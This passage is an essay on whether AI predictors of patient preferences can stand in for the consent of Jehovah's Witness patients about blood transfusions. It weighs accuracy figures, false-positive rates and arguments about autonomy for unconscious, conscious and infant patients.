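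Starke and Jox later helped build a prototype using a different kind of machine learning. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), it was right up to 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as relatives or somewhat more. Earp and colleagues hope for better, citing researchers who interviewed 1,052 people and simulated each one with a language model. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, for example, the simulations are right 68 percent of the time (85 percent of 80), not 85 percent.

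Doctors could not safely withhold a transfusion based only on a prediction, even from a much better predictor. Suppose one in 1,000 unconscious patients would refuse blood, and the system identifies every one of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. For each real refuser, it would also flag about ten people who want the blood. Its warning would be a good reason to look for a card or call the family, but not enough to withhold blood that a patient may need to survive.

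Starke and Jox's deeper objection is that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than getting the answer right. It also requires understanding her reasons, and the decision must come from another person who can recognize her as a person. Earp and colleagues reply that this holds a machine to a higher standard than a relative. If a sister correctly reports that the patient refused blood, without understanding why, nobody says the sister has failed to respect the patient. The reply is convincing for an unconscious patient, because the emergency rule already relies on guessing what she would say, and a more accurate guess serves her better. Starke and Jox are more persuasive when they predict that relatives will feel unable to disagree with a system once it has proved more accurate than they are.

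A conscious patient can answer for herself. If a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time forecasts that a Witness will accept red cells, a surgeon who transfuses her without asking still commits battery, even if she would have said yes. Asking her takes a minute and would catch the one patient in 100 whom the predictor gets wrong. The surgeon would have to ask even if the predictor were perfect, because the patient's consent authorizes the transfusion, just as votes, rather than accurate polls, put a candidate in office. A forecast of her refusal probably couldn't count as a refusal either, since the European Court requires a clear, specific and current decision. The forecast might still help a doctor interpret a real but outdated refusal card.

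In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues want the system to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, rather than predict exactly what she would say. A terror of needles, for example, would not count against an injection. That is sensible for someone who is unconscious, but it would be dangerous if a hospital used it to correct a patient who can speak. Julian Savulescu, one of the co-authors, argued in 1997 that a Witness's refusal rests on an irrational belief. Whoever designed the system would have to decide whether a Witness's belief about blood was one of her deepest values or an error to filter out.

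None of this works for a baby, who has written nothing and has no values to predict. If a system predicted that a girl born to Witness parents would probably share their faith as an adult, that would be a poor reason to withhold blood from her now. Her upbringing would help make the prediction true, and she will have no faith unless she lives long enough to form one.
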